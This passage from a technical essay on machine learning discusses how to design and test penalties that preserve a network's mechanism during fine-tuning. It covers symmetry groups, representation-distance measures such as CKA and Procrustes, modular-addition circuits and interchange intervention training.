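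Blass and his coauthors also doubt that sameness between programs is transitive. When Blass alphabetizes exam papers, he divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion, and then merges the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly doesn't seem to create a new algorithm, but enough small changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

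This is a problem for any group, because applying two of its transformations in a row gives another transformation in the group. In the four-weight network, rotating solution A by one degree barely changes how it divides the work between its two units. But a group that contains this rotation also contains the rotation by 53 degrees, which turns A almost exactly into C. A designer therefore can't use invariance to ignore small rotations and penalise large ones. A penalty that did this would have to rise gradually along the orbit, so it wouldn't be invariant under rotation.

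*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve the function of every program it is applied to. The distance is the lowest complexity, over all such chains, of the most complex rule in the chain. Because only the most complex rule counts, any number of simple steps gives a small distance. For a fixed number of exam papers, one short rule could increase the stack size again and again, so insertion sort would be close to mergesort. Doubrovinski also argues that no program can estimate this distance even roughly for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, so a penalty couldn't use it directly.

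Yanofsky answered Blass and his coauthors by accepting that the choice is subjective and studying all the possible definitions together. This answers the points about disagreement and purpose well, because different people can choose different groups. It doesn't answer the point about exam papers, because every definition in his correspondence still divides programs into classes.

A definition of an algorithm that suits programs may not suit networks. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which record the steps a program takes. The closest equivalent for a network would be its activations on every input, but these change when we merely relabel the hidden units.

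A designer could count a transformation of a network as leaving the mechanism unchanged if the architecture allows it, or if it preserves the output probabilities, the effects of internal interventions, or something else the user cares about. These rules can classify rotations differently, which matters when single neurons carry meaning.

### Symmetries of the architecture

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculated which linear changes before a nonlinear function σ can be undone after it. An invertible matrix A qualifies if there is an invertible matrix B such that

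σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

The matrices A that qualify form the intertwiner group of σ. B can differ from A. For example, if σ squares each entry, doubling the input multiplies the output by four, so A = 2I gives B = 4I.

| Nonlinear function | Intertwiner group |
|---|---|
| None | All invertible matrices |
| Sigmoid | Permutations |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive rescaling |
| Gaussian, exp(−z²/2) | Permutations with changes of sign |
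| A power such as z² | Permutations with any nonzero rescaling |

Most rotations don't qualify for ReLU. For example, a quarter turn takes the vector (0, −1) to (1, 0). ReLU maps the original vector to (0, 0) and the rotated one to (1, 0). No matrix B can turn (0, 0) into (1, 0), so the next layer's weights can't undo the rotation.

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly those matrices that map the positive axes to one another. Each positive axis corresponds to activity in a single neuron, so single neurons have a special status in a ReLU layer. A penalty whose invariances match the architecture's symmetries can distinguish a ReLU layer's activations from a rotated copy, but it has to ignore the rotation in a linear layer, even if a researcher has found a meaning for each neuron.

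They tested this on small image networks by transforming the input to a ReLU layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation. They also measured how many units in larger image networks responded to recognisable concepts. Rotating the activations didn't reduce this number in two networks that had no nonlinear function where the activations were measured, which suggests that the special status of single neurons comes from ReLU.

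The architecture's group may be too small for comparing separately trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks trained from different random starts, using only permutations and positive rescalings. At most layers the stitched networks lost less than about 10% accuracy, but they did clearly worse than networks stitched with an unrestricted linear map. The originals therefore differed by more than the order and scale of their neurons. This is less of a problem in fine-tuning, where the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model.

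### Equal output probabilities

A regulariser that ignores every transformation that preserves the output probabilities is a function-space penalty. Moving from A to C then counts as no change, even if the first unit of A has a clear meaning that C spreads across both units.

In the final layer of a language model, the output probabilities determine the embeddings only up to an invertible linear map, so this rule gives no reason to prefer single neurons to rotated combinations of them. It suits a designer who cares only about the model's current behaviour.

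### Equal effects of internal interventions

Two networks could also count as having the same mechanism if each intervention on the activations of one has a counterpart in the other with the same effect on the output.

Suppose the hidden units are linear and we can intervene only by deleting one unit at a time. Deleting the first unit of A changes the output from x to 0, while deleting the second has no effect. The same is true of B, so rescaling preserves the mechanism. In C, deleting the first unit leaves an output of 0.64x and deleting the second leaves 0.36x, so this rotation changes the mechanism.

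We get a different answer if researchers can delete any direction in the hidden layer. If u is a direction of length one, deleting the part of the activations along u leaves an output of

(a·b − (u·a)(u·b))x.

The direction (0.6, 0.8) in C now corresponds to the first unit in A. Every deletion in A has a counterpart in C, and the remaining output is always between 0 and x. D is still different, because deleting its first unit leaves −x, and no deletion in A gives that output.

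The designer therefore has to state which interventions count. If single neurons carry meaning and researchers plan to switch them off one at a time, the penalty shouldn't be invariant to rotations. If researchers plan to look for meaningful directions instead, it can be. But if they can use any invertible map to decide what to change, the test may not distinguish between mechanisms at all, as the results on alignment maps showed.

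### What the user cares about

A user may care how the model responds to further training. In the earlier example, one step of gradient descent towards 0.5x took the slope of A to about 0.90 and the slope of B to about −4.0. The same step takes the slope of C to 0.90 and that of D to 0.65. A and C respond the same way because rotating the weights rotates the gradient by the same amount.

In this network, the slope after a step of size η is

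(1 + η²r²)(a·b) − ηr·S,

where r is the error in the slope before the step and S is the sum of the squared weights. The new value of S also depends only on r, a·b and the old S, so the same is true at every later step. Two settings that compute the same function will therefore respond alike to gradient descent if their sums of squares are equal. For this purpose, the ordinary weight-decay penalty has the right invariance and the path norm does not, since the path norm treats A and B as the same.

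The answer depends on the optimiser. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, and its first step moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount. If that step is 0.1, the slope falls to 0.81 when training starts from A but to 0.74 when it starts from C. A designer who expects the network to be trained later with Adam therefore can't assume that rotations leave the mechanism unchanged.

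Other purposes lead to other groups. If a company monitors a model by reading one particular neuron, a rotation can break the monitor. Relabelling the neurons will also break it unless someone updates it to match, so even permutations may not belong in the group.

The table shows which of B, C and D have the same mechanism as A under each rule. The hidden units are linear except in the second row.

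| What has to stay the same | Same mechanism as A |
|---|---|
| Anything up to the architecture's symmetries, with linear units | B, C and D |
| Anything up to the architecture's symmetries, with ReLU units | B |
| Outputs | B, C and D |
| Effects of deleting single units | B |
| Effects of deleting any direction | B and C |
| Response to gradient descent | C |

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that learn modular addition show how these rules work on trained models. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. The networks represented the numbers as points on several circles, each with a different angle w between successive numbers.

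Zhong and colleagues described two ways to get from these points to an answer. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points to get a point inside the circle, then works out the sum from the direction of that point. This requires only an absolute value, which is easy to compute with ReLU units. For inputs a and b, the score (logit) that one circle gives to a possible answer c is

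clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 6 + 7. The points for 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre and the pizza algorithm gives every answer to 9 + 3 a score of zero. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

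A transformer with constant attention appeared to use the pizza algorithm, and one with ordinary trainable attention appeared to use the clock. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in the two inputs. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. When they removed all but three circles from each network's input, accuracy fell to 91.4% in the pizza network but stayed at 100% in the clock network. With only one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% of answers right and failed completely at certain values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

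These interventions distinguish the two networks. The networks' output probabilities also distinguish them, because their scores differ even when their answers agree. A KL penalty could therefore distinguish this clock network from this pizza network. But it would also distinguish two pizza networks that used different circles, although most researchers would say that both use the same algorithm.

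Function-preserving groups have the same limitation, because they connect only networks that compute exactly the same function. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the function, so deciding whether a network has kept its old mechanism requires a rule that can also compare networks with different outputs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a description that covers both algorithms. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows down the possible answers until only one is left. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

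This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds to a set of numbers close together on one of the circles. Combining neurons from several circles then identifies the answer. They could replace each first-layer neuron in many networks with a sum of two waves, one for each input, without reducing accuracy. In all the architectures they compared, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

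They accept that clock and pizza circuits can be very different in detail, and compare them to two programs that implement the same search algorithm with different data structures. Their claim is therefore compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues. A designer who adopted the more abstract description would not want to penalise a change from clock to pizza, but one who cared about the effects of removing circles would.

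A later paper with many of the same authors, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disagrees with Zhong and colleagues about the facts and concludes that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons in the layer after attention in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a single circle, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc in both networks, as we would expect from adding two points, whereas adding angles would have given an empty circle. The neurons in the clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

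The method can detect a real difference, because networks that received the two inputs side by side formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock pattern can't arise in this layer if each neuron has the simple two-wave form and the waves for the two inputs are offset in the same way on average. Whether real networks meet these conditions has to be measured.

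I don't think the shared disc settles whether the mechanisms are the same. It describes one layer, and the networks could still use that layer differently, which may be why the tests by Zhong and colleagues separated their two examples so clearly. A penalty that compared only the layer's shape would treat the networks as the same, but one based on removing circles might not.

A more direct test for a designer who cares about further training would be to fine-tune both networks to subtract instead of add, using only some pairs of numbers, and compare their answers on the remaining pairs. If the networks generalised differently, that would matter to the designer even if both used the same abstract algorithm.

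## How is a penalty with a chosen invariance built and tested?

After choosing which transformations to ignore, a designer has to build a penalty that ignores them. There are four main ways to make an ordinary penalty P invariant under a group:

| Construction | Invariant penalty |
|---|---|
| Minimise over the orbit | The lowest value of P(g·θ) over all g in the group |
| Use a standard form | P(c(θ)), where c takes every point of an orbit to the same point |
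| Use fixed quantities | Any function of quantities that no g changes |
| Average over the group | The average of P(g·θ) over all g in the group |

The same P can lead to a different penalty with each construction.

### Minimising over the orbit

Solution D of the four-weight network has a = (1, 1) and b = (2, −1), so its sum of squares is 7. Rescaling a hidden unit by c changes its contribution to the sum from aᵢ² + bᵢ² to c²aᵢ² + bᵢ²/c², which has a minimum of 2|aᵢbᵢ|. The minimum sum over rescalings is therefore 2·2 + 2·1 = 6, twice the path norm. For solution A this minimum is 2, so a penalty equal to the minimum still distinguishes D from A.

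If we minimise over all invertible matrices, the value for D also falls to 2. This follows from Braun and colleagues' formula, which says that with enough hidden units, the smallest sum of squared weights in a two-layer linear network is twice the sum of the singular values of W₂W₁. That minimum depends only on the function the network computes. Here it is 2|a·b|, so the penalty can't distinguish D from A.

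This construction fails if training could already reduce P to zero without making the intended change to the network, as with h² on the two-weight network, because the lower limit is then zero for every network.

The search for the best transformation takes the most computation because it has to be repeated at every training step. If the search misses the true minimum, the computed penalty is too high and no longer exactly invariant. When only one transformation gives the minimum, we can hold it fixed while computing the gradient, but the gradient can jump where two transformations tie.

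### Shape metrics

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, minimise over a group to compare representations. They used the method on 2,000 image networks and on regions of the mouse brain, but it can also serve as a penalty on distance from a reference model:

d(H, H₀) = minimum over T in G of ‖φ(H) − φ(H₀)T‖.

The designer chooses the group G and a preprocessing step φ.

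| Transformations to ignore | Preprocessing φ | Group G | How to find the best T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | None | Permutations | Assignment algorithm |
| Rotations and reflections | Subtract each unit's average | Rotations and reflections | Singular value decomposition |
| All invertible linear maps | Subtract the averages, then whiten | Rotations and reflections | Singular value decomposition |

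Williams and colleagues prove that d is a true distance if every transformation in G preserves lengths. In particular, d is zero only when some T in G turns φ(H₀) into φ(H), so it detects every difference that remains after preprocessing and that no transformation in G can remove.

Lengths matter because training could otherwise lower d by rescaling H, without changing the function. Suppose we skipped the whitening and let T be any invertible matrix. Training could shrink H tenfold and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. The best T would then shrink H₀ to match, and d would fall tenfold. Whitening removes differences in scale first, so that only rotations and reflections remain.

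For rotations and reflections, we can find the best alignment exactly. Rotating H instead of H₀ gives the same minimum, so we look for the matrix R that minimises ‖HR − H₀‖²:

1. Expand the square to get ‖H‖² + ‖H₀‖² − 2·tr(H₀ᵀHR), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R.
2. Write H₀ᵀH as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations or reflections, and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂, … that are never negative.
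3. Let Z = VᵀRU. Then tr(H₀ᵀHR) = tr(SZ) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …
4. Z is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives R = VUᵀ.

The smallest squared distance is therefore

‖H‖² + ‖H₀‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

For example, suppose the reference model's activations are (2, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Fine-tuning rotates both by a quarter turn and doubles the second, giving (0, 2) and (−2, 0). If we don't subtract averages, the ordinary squared distance is 13. The singular values of H₀ᵀH are 4 and 2, so the smallest squared distance after rotation is 8 + 5 − 2(4 + 2) = 1. This remaining distance comes from the doubling.

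With m inputs and n units, the calculation time grows as mn² + n³. For a layer of 4,096 units, n³ is about 69 billion.

A larger group also needs more inputs, because a flexible alignment can fit the particular inputs in a batch. When Williams and colleagues allowed rotations that mixed all positions and channels of an image layer, the estimated distance was still rising at 10,000 images. It settled sooner when they allowed only rotations that mixed the channels the same way at every position. A penalty computed on small batches could therefore be too low, especially with a large group.

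### Standard forms

One standard form for a sparse autoencoder fixes every decoder vector at length one. Using a standard form usually takes little compute because it needs no search, but the result depends on which form the designer picks.

In the four-weight network, we could rescale the units so that every nonzero outgoing weight has size 1. The sum of squares is then 2 for A, 2.54 for C and 7 for D. If we instead balance each unit so that its two weights have the same size, the sums are 2, 2 and 6. Both penalties are invariant under rescaling, but only the first has different values for A and C.

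The first form also has a serious flaw, because a tiny change in a weight can make the penalty jump. If we change b₂ in solution A from 0 to 0.001, the output stays the same because a₂ is zero. But the standard form turns 0.001 into 1, so the penalty rises from 2 to 3. Sorting the units by size to remove permutations can cause similar jumps when two units change places.

Whitening has a related problem, since it magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary. Williams and colleagues therefore also describe partial whitening, which multiplies the centred activations by

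αI + (1 − α)(HᵀH)^(−1/2).

Setting α to 0 gives full whitening, and setting it to 1 gives none. For values in between, the distance is exactly invariant only under rotations and reflections, but it is less sensitive to stretching than without whitening.

A standard form can also solve the problem CKA had with the two-unit layer whose output was 10h₂, if we multiply each activation by the length of its unit's outgoing weights before comparing. Rescaling h₂ and inversely rescaling its outgoing weight then leaves the weighted activations unchanged, but setting h₂ to zero removes the whole weighted representation. The drawback is that this penalty ignores h₁, because the next layer doesn't use it.

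### Quantities the group leaves fixed

A designer can avoid both searching and choosing a standard form by penalising only quantities that the group doesn't change. For an attention head, one such penalty is

‖QKᵀ − Q₀K₀ᵀ‖² + ‖VO − V₀O₀‖².

Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors of either product leaves the product unchanged. In a model of width 4,096, QKᵀ has almost 17 million entries, but we don't have to compute them all. For example, if the head has width 128, we can compute ‖QKᵀ‖² as tr(QᵀQ·KᵀK), which needs only the 128 × 128 matrices QᵀQ and KᵀK.

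However, this penalty is unsuitable for models with rotary position embeddings. In those models, QKᵀ determines only how strongly a position attends to itself, so the penalty could miss changes in attention between different positions.

There can also be too many fixed quantities. ResNet18 has far too many path products to list, and the matrix HHᵀ has an entry for every pair of inputs.

Fixed quantities may also give some differences too little weight. In the two-unit layer, setting h₂ to zero gives a squared distance of 0.01 after the best rotation, but the penalty ‖HHᵀ − H₀H₀ᵀ‖² is only 0.0001. Inner products square the activations, which gives directions with small activations even less weight.

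### Averaging over the group

Averaging avoids the jumps that come from ties, but it can take a lot of computation, since even ten hidden units have over 3.6 million permutations. Sampling some of them takes less computation but makes the invariance approximate. Rescalings are even harder to average over, because you can't average uniformly over all positive numbers.

Averaging can also destroy a comparison with a reference model. If we average ‖HR − H₀‖² over all rotations and reflections, the term that compares H with H₀ cancels, leaving

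‖H‖² + ‖H₀‖².

In the example with two inputs, this penalty is 10 for an exact copy of the reference representation and 5 for a layer whose activations are all zero, so training could lower it by erasing the layer. Minimising over rotations avoids this, because the penalty is then 0 for the copy and 5 for the erased layer.

### Penalising the effects of interventions

The ordinary path norm is the same for A and C. A designer can tell them apart, without giving up invariance to rescaling, by comparing outputs after changing something inside the network.

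With A as the reference model, we delete one hidden unit at a time, record the slope of the output after each deletion, and add up the squared differences from A's slopes. The penalty is 0 for B, 0.82 for C and 2 for D. Rescaling doesn't change the penalty, because deleting a unit removes its whole contribution, whatever its scale.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a related penalty in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their method, interchange intervention training, uses the same kind of swap that Sutter and colleagues used to test alignment maps. The designer supplies an algorithm and decides which neurons should hold each of its variables. After each swap, training pushes the network towards the answer the algorithm gives after the matching swap.

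*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines the total loss as task loss + λ × interchange loss, the same form other penalties take.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network has to decide whether two inputs are both 1. The algorithm stores each input separately, but the network's hidden units mix them slightly:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

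The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. Copying h₁ from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1) doesn't change the algorithm's output, which is still "true", because x₁ is 1 in both runs. But the network computes 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not greater than 1, so it outputs "false". The network was wrong on 6 of the 32 possible swaps. After one training step on a swap, it got all 32 right.

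A network with h₁ = 0.5x₁ and h₂ = 0.55x₂ has the same total as the original on every input and passes all 32 swaps, so the swaps distinguish two networks in the same fibre. Rescaling a unit and its outgoing weight doesn't change the results, because the copied activation is rescaled too.

If the interchange loss is zero, the network matches the algorithm under every swap of the chosen variables. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on tasks involving images, navigation instructions and relations between sentences. It gave better results than training on extra data or extra tasks derived from the same algorithm.

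Each swap needs two runs of the network, and the designer must already have an algorithm in mind. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this requirement with its own approach, in which the network learns from the effects of interventions without being given an algorithm. In fine-tuning, the reference model could replace the algorithm. The designer would make the same swap in both models and penalise the difference in their outputs.

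Weight noise can also distinguish networks with the same outputs, as Braun and colleagues showed. But noise of the same size in every weight isn't invariant under rescaling. If we instead multiply each weight by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance s², the expected squared change in the slope is

(2s² + s⁴)·((a₁b₁)² + (a₂b₂)²).

Apart from the constant, this is 1 for A and B, 0.54 for C and 5 for D. Simply minimising sensitivity to noise would favour C over A. To keep a network close to A, the designer could apply the same random factors to the trained and reference models and penalise the difference in their outputs.

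### Combining penalties with different blind spots

Two penalties that are both invariant to rescaling can differ in which networks they distinguish. The sum √|a₁b₁| + √|a₂b₂| distinguishes A from C, but it is about 1.4 for both C and a network with contributions of about 1.12 and −0.12. The path norm is 1 for C and about 1.24 for the other network, so using both penalties separates them.

The combination is still invariant under rescaling because both parts are. If we added the sum of squares to the path norm, the result would again penalise B for its scale. A combined penalty is invariant only under transformations that leave every part unchanged, unless the changes in the parts cancel.

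### Testing both sides

To test the penalty, the designer first applies many permutations, rescalings or other chosen transformations to the trained model, leaves the reference model alone, and confirms that the penalty doesn't change. The outputs should stay the same too, because otherwise the transformations don't preserve the function. The designer then swaps in a network with the same outputs but a mechanism known to be different, and confirms that the penalty rises.

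In the four-weight network, moving from A to B shouldn't matter if we want to ignore rescaling, while moving from A to D should matter if we care about cancellation:

| Penalty | A to B | A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2 to 100.01 | 2 to 7 |
| Minimised over rescalings | 2 to 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Minimised over all invertible matrices | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

Only the penalty minimised over rescalings passes both parts of the test. For larger networks, the designer should also run a KL penalty as a control. If the KL penalty rises, the two networks' outputs differ, and another penalty might pass only because it detects that difference.

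Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used a similar pair of tests to compare measures of representation distance. They wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and to respond little to changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, PWCCA (a weighted version of CCA) and the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection.

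The specificity test compared BERT language models trained from different random starts. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA and the Procrustes distance did better.

The sensitivity test removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the distance between models trained from different random starts. Before any removal, a linear readout trained to tell positive from negative sentences was 80% accurate.

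| Measure | Directions removed before detection | Readout accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

Since chance is 50%, most of the useful information was lost before CKA detected a change. With Ding and colleagues' normalisation, CKA and the Procrustes distance ignore the same rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, yet they gave different results. A designer should therefore test the particular penalty as well as choosing its invariance group.

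Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for some of their language tests, where higher is better.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment readout | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Directions removed and random start | Sentiment readout | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
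| Random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but every measure did poorly on the last two tests. The fine-tuning results complicate the specificity test, because different random seeds produced models with real differences in accuracy that a measure should detect. Exact function-preserving transformations are a safer check because they leave the outputs unchanged.

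These tests use accuracy to decide which differences matter, so they can't show whether a measure detects a change in mechanism that leaves accuracy the same. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, includes some tests that don't use the models' outputs as the ground truth.

### Finding symmetries that the designer missed

The first half of the test can only include transformations the designer knows about, and it is easy to leave some out. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists one involving softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give the same probabilities, but the squared distance between them is 27. A penalty on logit distance can avoid this problem by first subtracting the average logit from every logit in each set.

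In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) automate the search for symmetries by training an auxiliary network to produce changes to the original network's weights. The auxiliary network's loss favours changes that preserve the original network's outputs and combine as a group requires, and it penalises leaving the weights unchanged.

The search recovered known symmetries of small linear and ReLU networks. It also found changes that preserve the outputs only on a particular batch of data. Suppose a layer has 4,096 hidden units and the batch has 2,000 tokens. If 2,000 of the units have linearly independent activations on the batch, we can change the other 2,096 however we like, then adjust the outgoing weights of those 2,000 to restore the layer's outputs on that batch.

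Zhao and colleagues found small changes of this kind in the language model Pythia-1B for a fixed passage of 16 tokens. The median change to the selected weights was 0.069%. The outputs changed about 129 times less than after random changes of similar size.

Most of these newly found transformations shouldn't go into the penalty's group. Zhao and colleagues found that the outputs of a small network changed much more on new inputs, so the transformations didn't preserve the network's function. But training could still lower a penalty through them without changing the outputs on a fixed batch. Using new inputs at each training step would make this harder.

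Derivatives give a quick check of invariance. A smooth penalty is invariant under a connected group of smooth transformations, such as positive rescalings, exactly when its slope is zero in every direction in which the group can move the weights. In the two-weight network, rescaling moves the weights in the direction (w₁, −w₂). At (2, 3) with x = 1, the slope in this direction is 8 for h² and 0 for (w₁w₂)². Permutations need a separate check because they don't change the weights gradually.

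### Repeating the test after optimisation

Ding and colleagues tested distance measures on networks that had not been trained to lower them. A penalty also has to work on networks trained to lower it, so the designer should train networks that way and repeat the tests.

One way to test the penalty is to start from a different mechanism and lower the penalty while holding the outputs fixed. If we start from D and use the sum of squares minimised over rescalings, the penalty can fall from 6 to 2 only if neither contribution is negative, which means the cancellation is gone. But A and C both have a penalty of 2, so the network may end at C, without restoring the original division of work.

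The designer can also start from the reference model, hold the outputs and the penalty nearly fixed, and train the network towards a different mechanism. For example, interchange training could be used to make a transformer that sorts a list count instead. If this succeeds, the penalty doesn't prevent the switch from sorting to counting.

In both cases, the designer should judge the result on new inputs, with interventions that weren't part of the training loss. The optimisation should also run for at least as long as the planned fine-tuning. The feature penalty of Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked well at first, but misalignment returned through other directions after longer training.
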